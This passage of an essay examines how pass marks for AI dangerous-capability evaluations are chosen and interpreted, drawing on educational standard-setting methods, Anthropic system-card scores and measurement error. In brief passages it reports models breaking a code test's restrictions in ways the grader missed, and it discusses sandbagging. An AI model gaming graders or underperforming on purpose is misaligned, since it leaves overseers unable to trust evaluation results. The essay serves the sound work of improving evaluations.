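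Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% and 91.2% on the two tasks, both in the top zone. Converting every figure to odds, the share of success divided by the share of failure, would change the cutoffs to 1 and 4 and the results to about 5.5 and 10.4, which are still in the top zone.

The verdict does depend on whether the cutoffs and the results refer to the same kind of score. The 91.2% is the rate of succeeding at least once in five tries, but Anthropic gives the cutoffs as percentages without specifying a number of tries. If the tries are independent and every item is equally hard for the model, 91.2% over five tries corresponds to only 38.5% on a single try, which would fall in the rule-out zone of a single-try test. Under the same assumptions, an 80% cutoff for one try would be equivalent to a 99.97% cutoff for five. But if the model always solves some items and never solves the others, its single-try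 rate is also 91.2%.

Anthropic may still have been right to allow five tries. An attacker can also try more than once, so the five-try rate may be the better guide to danger. But the cutoffs then have to be chosen with five tries in mind.

By September 2026, Anthropic had kept the 0.80 line on these tasks but changed its meaning. In the card for Mythos 5.1, a score above the line is a sign of "notable capability" and no longer rules anything in. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the line on both tasks but below Opus 4.5 on both, although Anthropic describes it as generally more capable than earlier models. Anthropic calls the newer figures "end-to-end scores", so it may have counted attempts differently. Either way, both models are above the line, and comparing figures from the two cards is not a sound way to rank them.

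### When a higher score does not mean more danger

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the wider the gap between what a test measures and what someone claims from the result, the more evidence the claim needs. For example, a system that solves olympiad mathematics problems can probably also solve textbook linear algebra, but the same result is weak evidence of human-level reasoning. Similarly, the virology scores are good evidence that Opus 4.5 can complete tasks of this kind on a computer. Using them to decide whether it could help a novice obtain a virus requires a further reason to think that models with higher scores would help more.

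Scores can rise even when the ability being tested does not. One of Anthropic's tests asked models to make a piece of code run faster, and two versions restricted how they could do so. The software around the model kept prompting it to look for further improvements, and recent models often responded by breaking the restrictions in ways that the automatic grader missed. The scores reflected both skill and willingness to ignore instructions, and Anthropic stopped relying on those two versions. It also plans to retire its test of whether models can design DNA orders that evade screening. That test's grader may reject some valid designs and accept others that would not produce a working virus.

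Scores can also understate the danger. Anthropic found that the version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks, although it did not think this much affected its conclusions. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be more serious. If the most dangerous models could recognise a test and score low on purpose, the chance of danger would be high at both ends of the scale and lower in the middle. A single cutoff would then be the wrong kind of rule, because it would clear the models that most needed safeguards.

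Even a good test supports comparisons only between results from the same conditions. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined public records from tests of AI agents. On simulated customer service for a telecoms company, o4-mini succeeded on between 42.1% and 98.9% of tasks, depending on the mode it ran in. With a cutoff of either 50% or 80%, it would pass in one mode and fail in another. Rankings can also depend on the grader. On a test of web agents, expert graders put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an automatic grader put GPT-4o first.

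Two models swapped ranks when Anthropic updated its test of image-based virology questions. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new one, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and then 0.55. Anthropic does not regard differences of this size as meaningful. They also don't affect whether either model passes, because the pass mark is the expert average of 0.221, far below all four scores. A pass mark of 0.57, however, would have passed only Claude Opus 5 on the old version and only Claude Mythos 5 on the new one.

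When human scores set the pass mark, the conditions people worked under also matter. On the RNA task, the human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computing with tools and an allowance of a million tokens, the units of text in which models read and write. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, priced the tokens at 50 dollars and the specialists' time at roughly 150 to 250 dollars an hour, and estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. It recommended that Anthropic allow the model more computation or show how the score changes with it. Anthropic reports that the model's average score passed the 75th-percentile mark, but does not report that it passed the best participant's mark, although one of the model's eight attempts beat that person at prediction. If the model would do much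 better with more resources, an average below the higher mark under the current limits is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

### Halfway marks and safety margins

People often want to know how close a model is to a threshold, and a ranking cannot show that. For the unrestricted version of the code-speeding test, Anthropic estimated that a 4-fold speedup represents about one hour of human work and a 200-fold speedup about eight hours. A model that achieves the 4-fold speedup has covered about 2% of the distance to the 200-fold mark when measured by speedup, 13% by hours of human work, and 26% by doublings of speed. All three units rank models in the same order, but a model that is halfway to the threshold in one unit is not halfway in the others.

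Anthropic made a claim of this kind when it judged that Opus 4.5 could not replace a junior researcher. It considered it significant that the model had "just barely reached" the cut scores for ruling the ability out, and had not greatly exceeded them. This description is natural for one set of research tasks, where the model scored 0.604 against a cut score of 0.6. It is less natural for the unrestricted coding test, where the model's best speedup was 252-fold against a cut score of 100, and for a task in training a small language model, where it was 16.5-fold against 4. Whether those margins are narrow or wide depends on the unit used to measure them, which the cut scores do not specify.

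The same problem affects safety margins measured in points. A developer might decide to begin preparing safeguards at 70% on a test whose pass mark is 80%. This rule is sound, because 70% is another pass mark and the same models reach it if the scores are relabelled in a way that preserves their order. But the ten-point gap is not a fixed amount of capability. It may not give the developer the same amount of time as ten points on another test, or even as the gap between 40% and 50% on the same one.

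### Averaging tests and comparing models

Averaging scores over several tests is riskier than it looks, because it lets points on one test offset points on another. Suppose models M and N take two tests, and in the second the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent. An evaluator could report the second test as the success rate on a single try or as the rate of at least one success in five tries.

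| | Test 1 | Test 2, one try | Average | Test 2, five tries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 70 | 10 | 40 | 41 | 55.5 |
| N | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 76 | 63 |

M has the higher average when the evaluator reports one try, but N has the higher average with five, although neither model has changed. N is better than M on test 2 either way. Separate pass marks for each test would have avoided this reversal. With marks of 60 on test 1 and 20 on test 2, M passes only the first and N only the second. If the evaluator reports five tries instead of one, the mark of 20 becomes 67 and the results stay the same.

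The virology results show the same pattern. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.5 exceeded the scores of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by its own figures Opus 4.5 scored lower on the first task (0.845 against 0.89) and higher only on the second (0.912 against 0.88). Sonnet 4.5 has the higher average score, 0.885 against 0.879, but if the scores are converted to odds before averaging, Opus 4.5 has the higher average, 7.9 against 7.7.

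Under a more cautious comparison, one model is better than another only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This is a partial order, meaning that it can leave some pairs unranked. It needs no common unit, and applying a different increasing function to each test's scores doesn't change it. On the printed figures, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are unranked, as are M and N.

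Versions of a single model can be unranked too. Anthropic noticed that some training snapshots of Opus 4.5 did better on weapons tests and others on cyberattack or autonomy tests. For each test, it used the highest score from any snapshot. Applying this method to M and N would produce a composite that scores 70 on test 1 and 25 on test 2, at least as high as either model on both. A model with those scores may not exist, so the method may overstate the danger, but it removes the need to decide how many points in biology offset a point in hacking.

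The average score on a single test can also hide a choice of weights. Huang looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from 12 code repositories. One agent completed 79.2% of them and another 78.8%. When Huang gave each repository equal weight, the first agent scored 76.8% and the second 78.0%, which reversed their order, although neither gap was large enough to establish which agent was better. Neither set of weights is more correct in general. For a dangerous capability, the weights should reflect how much each kind of task contributes to the danger, but the number of questions of each kind in a test is seldom set on that basis.

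### Any test or every test

The argument for a single cutoff is weaker when several tests matter. If danger rises with the score on each test, a sensible rule that requires safeguards for one model must also require them for any model that does at least as well on every test. Cutoffs are the only rules that meet this condition when there is one test, but many different rules meet it when there are two or more, including a cutoff on a weighted average.

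Two of these rules involve no averaging. An "any" rule requires safeguards if the model passes at least one test, and an "all" rule requires them only if it passes every test. Both depend only on pass marks, so relabelling each test's scores separately doesn't change the result. The same is true of counting passes. On six short computational biology tasks, for example, Opus 4.5 crossed three of the cut scores for ruling out help to state weapons programmes. But a count treats all passes as equally important, which is a judgment about danger that can't be derived from the scores.

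Whether a rule requires success on any part of a test or on all parts can decide the outcome. Anthropic applied an "all" rule to the four LAB-Bench sets of biology questions. Opus 4.5 scored above the human level on three, so it did not reach the threshold, but it would have under an "any" rule. Anthropic changed the rule for the DNA design test between cards. For Opus 4.5, success with at least one pathogen was enough to reach the threshold. For Mythos 5.1, even the lower of two levels of concern required success with all ten. Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for one pathogen, so it fell far short of this much stricter rule.

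If a developer adds tests without reconsidering the rule, an "any" rule becomes stricter and an "all" rule becomes more lenient. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests by luck, an "any" rule will flag it 40% of the time. If a dangerous model has a 90% chance of passing each, an "all" rule will catch it only 35% of the time.

### What a higher score is supposed to mean

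The right way to combine tests depends on how the skills behind them combine. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that every evaluation relies on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one, and that evaluators should first decide what a higher score is supposed to mean. Most AI evaluations report average accuracy, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory instead takes account of which questions the model got right. Cognitive diagnostic models, a third approach, describe a test-taker by a list of skills and each question by the skills it requires.

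Two versions of diagnostic models correspond closely to the two rules for combining tests. In one, a question requires all of its listed skills. In the other, any one of them is enough, because there are several ways to reach the answer. Both allow for slips by test-takers who have the skills and lucky guesses by those who don't. An "all" rule would be appropriate if a model needed several skills together to make a weapon, because failing a single good test would then rule out the capability. If there were several independent routes, each needing one skill, an "any" rule would be appropriate.

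Misuse usually involves a person as well as a model, which complicates the choice. Together they may need every skill, but either can supply each one. Opus 4.5's weakness at interpreting figures offers little protection against a user who can read a graph. For this kind of threat, an "all" rule should cover only the skills the user is likely to lack, which differ between an undergraduate and a state laboratory.

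Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source models on eight kinds of language and reasoning task, using several wordings of each question. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model was equally accurate on two of the tasks and received a lower ability estimate on one because that task's questions were easier. A pass mark based on accuracy would treat those two results the same, but one based on estimated ability might not.

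The estimates of particular skills depended even more on the theory. One diagnostic model attributed poor results on film recommendations to weak social reasoning. A richer model included world knowledge as a separate skill and attributed part of the failure to that, and its estimates of social reasoning for the same systems were markedly higher. The choice of theory could therefore determine which systems passed a threshold on social reasoning.

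Jo and Wilson also warn against applying these theories from human testing to AI models unchanged. In these theories, a person's errors are random and average out over many questions. An AI model's results can shift systematically with the wording of the question, the settings and the surrounding conversation, so asking more questions in the same style will not remove the error.

One objection to this theorising is that a benchmark only has to predict real-world outcomes. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters, but reply that an explicit theory makes clearer what the benchmark is predicting. The objection has some force for a pass mark, because the cutoff argument requires danger to rise with the score, and it could do so even if nobody could explain which skills the score reflects. But there are very few outcomes against which to check a test of bioweapons skills, so developers have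 to rely on some theory of why a higher score should mean more danger. Jo and Wilson suggest analysing results under several plausible theories where feasible. If the same models pass under each, the developer does not need to settle which theory is right.

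## How people choose the pass mark

A ranking of models does not show where the cutoff should go. School systems, medical boards and licensing agencies have had to choose cutoffs for decades, and testing specialists have developed procedures for doing so, known as standard setting.

Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, distinguished the performance standard from the passing score. The performance standard describes how good someone must be for some purpose, such as treating patients safely. The passing score is a point on the scale of a particular test. Procedures for choosing a pass mark have to connect the two. In AI safety frameworks, the capability threshold is the performance standard and the cut score is the passing score.

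Early standard setters often assumed that a correct cut score existed and that their job was to find it. Many specialists had given up this idea by the time Cizek published *Setting Passing Scores* (1996). *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) describes a panel of judges as translating a policy decision into a point on a scale. The panel usually only recommends a cut score, which a board with legal authority then accepts, adjusts or rejects.

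### Three ways to set a cut score

The best-studied method is named after William Angoff, who outlined it in 1971. The judges first agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just meets the performance standard. For each question, each judge then estimates the chance that such a person would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums across judges is the cut score.

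Here is an invented example with three judges and four questions.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Question 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Question 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Question 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 2.40 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.47 |

The cut score is 2.47 out of 4, so candidates need three correct answers to pass. If judge B had set the score alone, two would have been enough.

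Panels often rate the questions twice, and judges can see how their ratings compare with everyone else's before the second round. In an example that Cizek reproduces, 13 judges rated ten questions. Their individual cut scores ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, while the average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%. The judges' closer agreement is not evidence that their cut scores became more accurate. A larger panel usually gives a more stable average, but the standard formula for its error assumes that the organisers drew the judges at random and independently, which they seldom do.

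The bookmark method, which dates from 1996, spares judges from estimating a probability for every question. The organisers print the questions in order of difficulty, one to a page, with the easiest first. Each judge places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would have less than a 67% chance of answering correctly. The organisers then use an item response model to find the ability at which someone has exactly a 67% chance on the last question before the bookmark. In the simplest such model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty δ:

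P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Setting P to 0.67 gives θ = δ + 0.708.

Suppose a test has four questions with difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the judges place the bookmark just after the second. The cut is then an ability of 0.708, which gives a 67% chance of answering the second question correctly. Someone with that ability would average 2.16 correct answers, so the cut score is 54%. Some researchers prefer a 50% chance for this model. If the bookmark stayed in the same place, that would lower the cut to an ability of 0 and the cut score to 40%, an average of 1.62 correct answers. Judges ought to compensate by placing the bookmark later, but in 2004 Cizek and colleagues still considered it an open question how well people can apply a probability criterion like this.

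In the contrasting groups method, judges assess candidates rather than questions. They use what they know about each candidate from outside the test to sort the candidates into competent and not competent. The candidates then take the test, and the organisers look for the score that best separates the two groups.

Suppose 100 competent and 100 incompetent candidates take a test. With a cut score of 60, 25 competent candidates fail and 15 incompetent ones pass. With a cut of 40, 5 competent candidates fail and 50 incompetent ones pass, and with a cut of 80, 65 fail and 3 pass. The cut of 60 produces the fewest errors, 40 in all. But if passing an incompetent candidate does five times as much harm as failing a competent one, the weighted total is 255 at a cut of 40, 100 at a cut of 60 and 80 at a cut of 80, so the highest cut is best. In a dangerous-capability test, the more harmful error is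 usually clearing a dangerous model because it scored below the cut, which would favor a lower cut.

The judges' strictness also affects the cut score. Shepard (1980) explains in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* that judges who put doubtful cases in the incompetent group raise that group's scores and therefore the cut score. On a New Jersey mathematics test for eleventh-grade students, the competent and incompetent groups overlapped so much that the calculated cut score would have passed everybody. One possible explanation is that the weakest students had already dropped out of school.

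### Different methods, different cuts

Comparing two other methods gives an idea of how much the choice of procedure matters. In Leo Nedelsky's 1954 method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. If they cross out two of five options, the candidate has a one in three chance of answering correctly. In Robert Ebel's 1972 method, judges sort the questions by difficulty and relevance, then estimate how many in each category a borderline candidate would get right.

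In 1976 Barbara Andrew and James Hecht had eight judges apply Ebel's and Nedelsky's methods to a 180-question examination for certifying professional workers. Ebel's method produced a cut score of 69% and Nedelsky's 46%. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, estimated that if the candidates' scores followed a bell curve around an average of 50%, about 7% would pass under Ebel's method and 63% under Nedelsky's. In a later study of surgery candidates, 23% failed with Nedelsky's method and 46% with a variant of Ebel's.

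Nedelsky's arithmetic partly explains the difference. A candidate who cannot rule out every wrong answer has at most a 50% chance of answering correctly, so no question can have a value between 50% and 100%. Judges who are reluctant to give a question 100% must give it 50% or less. The measurement specialist Ronald Hambleton argued that such differences were predictable, because the methods define competence differently. Shepard did not accept this as a defence, because a specialist might see the different definitions in the formulas but a school board would not, and both results were labelled "minimal competence".

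Some examiners chose a method for setting the pass mark based on the result it gave. The committee for a national licensing examination in landscape architecture switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's because state boards expected more candidates to pass. In Georgia, officials set the pass mark for new teachers at the minimum acceptable level of knowledge, then lowered it by three standard errors of measurement to be safe. Too few candidates passed to fill the vacancies, so the officials replaced it with a pass mark that produced roughly the number of teachers they needed.

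AI developers can face a similar temptation if they choose or revise a cut score after seeing a model's results. Nedelsky advised instructors to agree on any adjustments before they knew the students' scores. Anthropic stopped treating 0.80 on its long virology tasks as a rule-in mark after Opus 4.5 exceeded it. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but outsiders can judge such a change more easily if the developer explains it before testing the next model.

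### Are cut scores arbitrary?

In a monograph that became a widely debated article in 1978, Glass concluded that every attempt to derive a cut score "is either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises".

Glass argued that a mark such as "80% correct" can be easy or hard to reach, depending on the questions. Two questions on a standard reading test covered the same narrow skill, recognising words spelled with "ir". Among second-grade pupils, 88% picked out "girl" from "goal" and "grill", but only 56% picked out "firm" from "form" and "farm". A mark of 80% would be much harder to reach on a test made of questions like the second. In Glass's view, many experts set their marks by "counting backwards from 100%", allowing for some lapses but giving little thought to how hard the questions were. There is reason to suspect the same of round figures in AI evaluations, such as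 50% and 80%, unless the developer can connect them to the difficulty of the tasks.

He also doubted that minimal competence exists. Toxicologists once used the idea of a minimal lethal dose, which would kill all or most animals of a species when a slightly smaller dose would kill none. They dropped it because animals vary and no such dose exists. Similarly, whatever typing speed above zero someone proposes as the minimum for a secretary, some secretaries will type more slowly and keep their jobs. Weighing the harm from wrong passes against the harm from wrong failures did not satisfy him either, because somebody still has to decide how much each error matters.

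Glass recommended judging change instead. People who cannot agree on whether a school's reading scores are good can usually agree that a rise is better than a fall. He illustrated the risk of new absolute standards with a Florida school district. In 1975 the district stopped defining intellectual disability as an IQ below 75 and began requiring a child to fall below several cutoffs at once. Few children met the new definition, so large numbers moved into ordinary classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them. After a chaotic month, the district restored the old rule. Glass thought the district should have reduced the share of children in special classes from about 10% to 7% or 8% and watched what happened.

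The best-known reply came from the testing specialist James Popham, who argued that "arbitrary" can mean either "based on judgment" or "capricious". Cut scores depend on human judgment, but they need not be capricious, because people can judge carefully, with relevant information and for reasons they can defend. Popham, Hambleton and the philosopher Michael Scriven also argued that an imperfect standard may be better than none. An agency that must decide who may practise medicine would still have to make that judgment without a cut score, but the judgment would be less visible.

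Shepard thought this reply depended on how people use the test. A licensing board has to pass or fail each candidate, but someone evaluating a school programme can look at all the pupils' scores without dividing them into two groups. Even when judges set a cut score carefully, the people just above it differ little from those just below. A decision about safeguards resembles licensing, since a developer must release a model with some set of protections or hold it back. Popham's defence therefore applies, but only if the developer has exercised the kind of judgment he described and can give its reasons.

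According to Kane, someone who defends a cut score needs evidence that the score corresponds to the performance standard and that the standard suits the purpose of the decision. Procedural evidence covers who the judges were, how they were trained and whether they understood the task. Internal evidence includes how far the judges agreed and whether their judgments were consistent across kinds of question. External evidence includes whether people who pass go on to perform adequately and whether another method gives a similar cut score. Such evidence can show that a cut score is badly wrong, but it can't prove that one is exactly right.

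### The American achievement levels

The largest public trial of these ideas is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has reported on American pupils since 1969. Its governing board sorts results into Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels, using cut scores that panels of judges recommended.

In 1993 a National Academy of Education panel that included Shepard called the modified Angoff procedure behind the NAEP levels "fundamentally flawed". The panel doubted that judges could form a clear idea of a borderline pupil and keep it in mind through a long series of questions. It recommended that NAEP stop using any method that builds a cut score from judgments about single questions. Cizek noted that these criticisms had received little empirical study by 1996 and expected such methods to remain common.

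In 1994 Congress allowed NAEP to use its achievement levels only on a trial basis. According to *The Status of Achievement Levels*, the trial can end only if the Commissioner of Education Statistics finds the levels "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". This condition was still in force in 2017, when the National Assessment Governing Board cited it in its *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading*.

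That response addressed the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017), which found that the judges' cut scores varied considerably. The organisers had expected the disagreement to shrink from round to round, but it did not do so consistently. The cuts also differed between question formats and between easy and hard questions. These differences fail Kane's internal check, because if judges have one borderline pupil in mind, that pupil's ability should come out the same whichever questions they consider. NAEP released its results without resolving these problems, and the National Academies concluded that the validity of the levels needed more work.

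The choice of cut score also affects what people conclude about progress. Andrew Ho (2008), in *The Problem With "Proficiency"*, showed that trends in the percentage of pupils who reach a level depend on where the cut lies. Suppose two groups of pupils have bell-shaped scores with the same spread. Group X's average starts one standard deviation above group Y's, and both averages then rise by half a standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of each group above a low cut, set at Y's original average, and above a high cut, set half a standard deviation above X's original average.

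| | Group X | Group Y | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut | 84 → 93 | 50 → 69 | 34 → 24 |
| High cut | 31 → 50 | 7 → 16 | 24 → 34 |

The average gap between the groups has not changed, but an official using the low cut would report that it had narrowed by ten points, and one using the high cut that it had widened by ten. The percentage of pupils who pass changes fastest when the cut is near the middle of a group's scores, where most of the pupils are.

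The same thing can happen with AI results that measure how often something exceeds a mark, such as the share of experts a model outscores or the share of its attempts that succeed. If a model's typical performance improves steadily, this share will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A sudden jump in the share of experts outscored may mean only that the model has reached the range where most experts score.

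### Human scores as cut scores for AI

Anthropic used human performance as the pass mark for several of its biology tests. California similarly let students aged 16 and over leave high school early if they scored as well as the median graduating senior. Glass objected that this kind of pass mark describes other people's performance, not what a student can do. Shepard defended California's choice because the state wanted to know whether a student already knew about as much as a typical graduate, which made graduating seniors the relevant comparison group.

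The expert average on the image-based virology questions is harder to defend in this way. The questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and each requires several true-or-false judgments. In the version Anthropic used, an answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no incorrect ones. Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, more than twice the experts' 22.1%, but nobody has shown that a model begins to help novices significantly when it reaches the experts' score.

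The mark could be too high. Experts missed almost four in five of these questions on average, yet many of them could presumably give a novice a lot of help with laboratory work. A model that scored 15% might be able to as well, so a score below the mark is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. The mark could also be too low, if models can answer the questions but lack other abilities that make experts useful. Anthropic says it is unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge.

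An average can also hide large differences among the experts. If half scored 10% and half scored 34.2%, the average would still be 22.1%, although nobody scored close to it. A developer that wants to know when a model could replace a scarce specialist might do better to use the best experts' scores. One that wants an early warning might use the score of the weakest expert who can still do the relevant work.

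The pass mark on LAB-Bench was also human performance. Opus 4.5 scored 90.7% on laboratory protocols, 85.2% on DNA sequences, 75.8% on cloning and 69.2% on figures. The model could crop the figures but had no search or bioinformatics tools. Because it lacked those tools, a score below human level is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill, as with the resource limits on the RNA task.

Anthropic was more cautious about SecureBio's creative biology questions, which concern unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Biology PhDs averaged 14% on a subset of the questions in a preliminary trial, and Opus 4.5 scored 52.4%. This is a bigger lead relative to the human baseline than on the virology test, but Anthropic did not treat it as crossing a cut score. It expects a model that does badly on these questions to be unable to help with creative weapons development, but says it is unclear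 what the passing score should be.

In Kane's terms, Anthropic has a score and a performance standard for the creative biology test but no argument connecting them. That is a sound reason for caution, but it also applies to the virology test, where the expert average provides a number but not that argument. The virology test does inform a different decision, however. It bears on ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic already had in place, so a false alarm there would have less serious consequences than one on the creative biology test, which bears on ASL-4.

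Anthropic instead uses the creative biology score as a weak signal of whether new models are improving on old ones, much as Glass recommended for schools. The two preceding models had both scored 48.8%. But Anthropic also warns of a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small gains hides the crossing of an important threshold. A teacher can welcome better reading without knowing what level is enough, but a developer needs to know when a model can help with a weapon, and a gain of 3.6 points is little evidence of that. Glass conceded that anyone who relies on change must still decide how much change is too much.

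### Could a panel set the cut instead?

A developer could try Angoff's method on the virology test by asking virologists to imagine the least capable model that could significantly help a novice, and to estimate its chance of answering each question correctly. Teachers can base such estimates on the many borderline students they have taught, but no virologist has worked with a model known to be only just capable of giving that help. The questions that are hard for models may also differ from those that are hard for people, so judges would take a risk by relying on their experience of students.

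The contrasting groups method would need a set of dangerous models and a set of safe ones, sorted by evidence other than the test. Developers have judged that some models reached a threshold, but they relied partly on these same tests, so using their judgments to set the cut score would be circular. Glass had the same objection to setting one examination's cut score from the pass list of another, since that only raises the question of how the other examiners chose theirs. Evidence from supervised laboratory trials on harmless organisms could avoid this circularity, if researchers ran them with enough different models.

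Anthropic's partners helped it choose a lower and an upper bound for each of its short computational biology tasks. Under professional standards for educational testing, which Cizek and colleagues quote, test-makers should document why they chose a cut score, the judges' qualifications, whether the judges worked independently and how far they agreed. The system card describes how subject experts from the company Faculty.ai analysed the model's work by hand, but it does not give this information about the choice of bounds. Publishing it would let other biologists see whether the bounds reflect a shared view of the danger or only one group's guess.

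Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, suggest working in the other direction, from the decision to the test. A developer or regulator first settles what it is deciding, then describes how harm could occur, picks out the abilities that would make a critical difference, and only then chooses the level at which each becomes dangerous. It can base that level on unacceptable risk or on a baseline, such as what attackers can already do. They propose that any capability threshold should be:

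- reasonably convenient to measure;
- closely tied to the threat, with a reason why reaching it makes the harm more likely;
- easy to resolve, so that experts looking at the results would agree on whether the model has reached it.

The expert average on the virology test is a convenient pass mark, and people can easily agree on whether a model exceeds it, since a score of 47.7 is clearly above 22.1. But the mark is only weakly linked to the threat. Anthropic's written threshold, "significantly help", describes the threat directly, although experts could disagree about whether the same results meet it. Gekker and colleagues want people to have that argument while designing the evaluation, because a dispute over a finished result is much more damaging.

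The paper's own example leaves much to judgment. A decision-maker worries that software developers working at power stations or similar sites could use AI to attack their employers. The critical ability is moving between computers inside a network while running malicious code, and a model reaches the threshold if its code does this and causes damage 10% of the time. This threshold is easy to check and clearly connected to the threat, but the paper gives no reason for choosing 10% over 5% or 20%. An insider who could make ten independent attempts without being caught would succeed at least once 65% of the time with such a model, and 40% of the time with one that worked on only 5% of attempts. Whether 10% is low enough therefore depends on how many attempts the site's defences would allow. A panel of security experts could estimate that number, but it can't be found by testing the model alone.

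## Measurement error near the pass mark

A model that took the same test twice would seldom get exactly the same score, because it might answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A different set of equally suitable questions might also raise or lower its score. Testing specialists define the true score as the average over many imagined repetitions of the test, and the standard error of measurement as the typical distance between a single score and that average. Despite its name, the true score can still be a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

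Measurement error near a cut score leads to two kinds of mistake. In a false "below", the model's true score is at or above the cut but its measured score is below it, so a developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. In a false "above", the true score is below the cut but the measured score reaches it by chance, so the developer adds unnecessary safeguards.

### One hundred questions and a cut of 50%

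Suppose a test has 100 independent questions and a cut score of 50%, and a model gets 45 right. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.0497,

or about 5 percentage points. The model is only one standard error below the cut. A model with a true score of exactly 50% would get 45 or fewer right 18% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the model belongs below the line.

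A developer might want no more than a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true score is 50% or higher. If results follow a bell curve, 5% of them fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the average. The standard error for a true score of 50% is 5 points, so the cutoff is 50 − 1.645 × 5 = 41.8, and the developer can rule the capability out only if the model gets 41 or fewer right. An exact calculation also gives a limit of 41, because a model with a true score of 50% gets 41 or fewer right 4.4% of the time and 42 or fewer 6.7% of the time.

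The gap between 41 and 50 is a guard band, a margin that makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. A developer who worried more about unnecessary safeguards could put the band on the other side and treat a model as above the cut only if it got 59 or more right. The table shows how often each rule would treat a model as below the cut.

| True score | No guard band (49 or fewer) | Band below the cut (41 or fewer) | Band above the cut (58 or fewer) |
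|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97% | 62% | over 99% |
| 45% | 82% | 24% | over 99% |
| 50% | 46% | 4% | 96% |
| 55% | 13% | under 1% | 76% |
| 60% | 2% | under 1% | 38% |

With the band below the cut, the developer almost never clears a model whose true score is 55% but adds unnecessary safeguards 76% of the time when the true score is 45%. With the band above the cut, the two error rates swap. Officials in Georgia used a guard band when they lowered the pass mark for teachers by three standard errors to protect candidates from failing by bad luck.

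A developer can also use both bands and collect more evidence about any model that scores between 42 and 58. Anthropic's thresholds of 50% and 80% on its long virology tasks left a middle zone of this kind.

A longer test makes both mistakes rarer. The developer would need about 850 questions to have a 90% chance of clearing a model with a true score of 45% while keeping the 5% limit for a model at 50%. But adding questions doesn't help with a model whose true score is exactly at the cut. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) describes the same problem in factories, which approve a production process after measuring a sample of parts. If the process is exactly at the required standard, its chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows. More questions only narrow the range of true scores around the cut where luck matters a lot, and halving that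 range takes four times as many questions.

### Small tests and clustered questions

The calculation above assumed that the bell curve was a good approximation and that the questions were independent. Both assumptions often fail in AI evaluations.

The central limit theorem, or CLT, justifies using a bell curve for the average of a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that on small tests, the resulting error ranges contained the true value less often than they should have, both for single models and for comparisons between two. The paper advises against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and notes that evaluators often split even large benchmarks into small parts.

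The problem is clearest when a model completes all or none of the tasks. If a model completes all ten tasks on a test, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/10) = 0, implying no uncertainty. But a model with a true score of 74% would complete all ten about 5% of the time. Similarly, a model that fails all ten could have a true score as high as 26%. For a single model and independent questions, the paper found that simple alternatives to the bell curve work as well as more complex Bayesian methods.

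Questions are clustered if they share something, such as the same virus or piece of software, that makes a model likely to get them all right or all wrong. Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.5. The variance (the square of the standard error) is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error rises from 5 points to 8.7, and the model must get about 36 or fewer right, instead of 41, to be ruled out. If the model always got all five questions in a group right or all five wrong, the test would be only as informative as one with 20 questions.

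Repeated attempts at the same task are clustered too. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 15 times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and reported an average success rate of 65.4%. If the 1,335 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 points. If every attempt at a given task had the same result, the extra attempts would add no information and the standard error would be 5 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating error ranges, cites a 2024 analysis by Miller in which accounting for repeated attempts made standard errors more than three times as large as those evaluators usually report.

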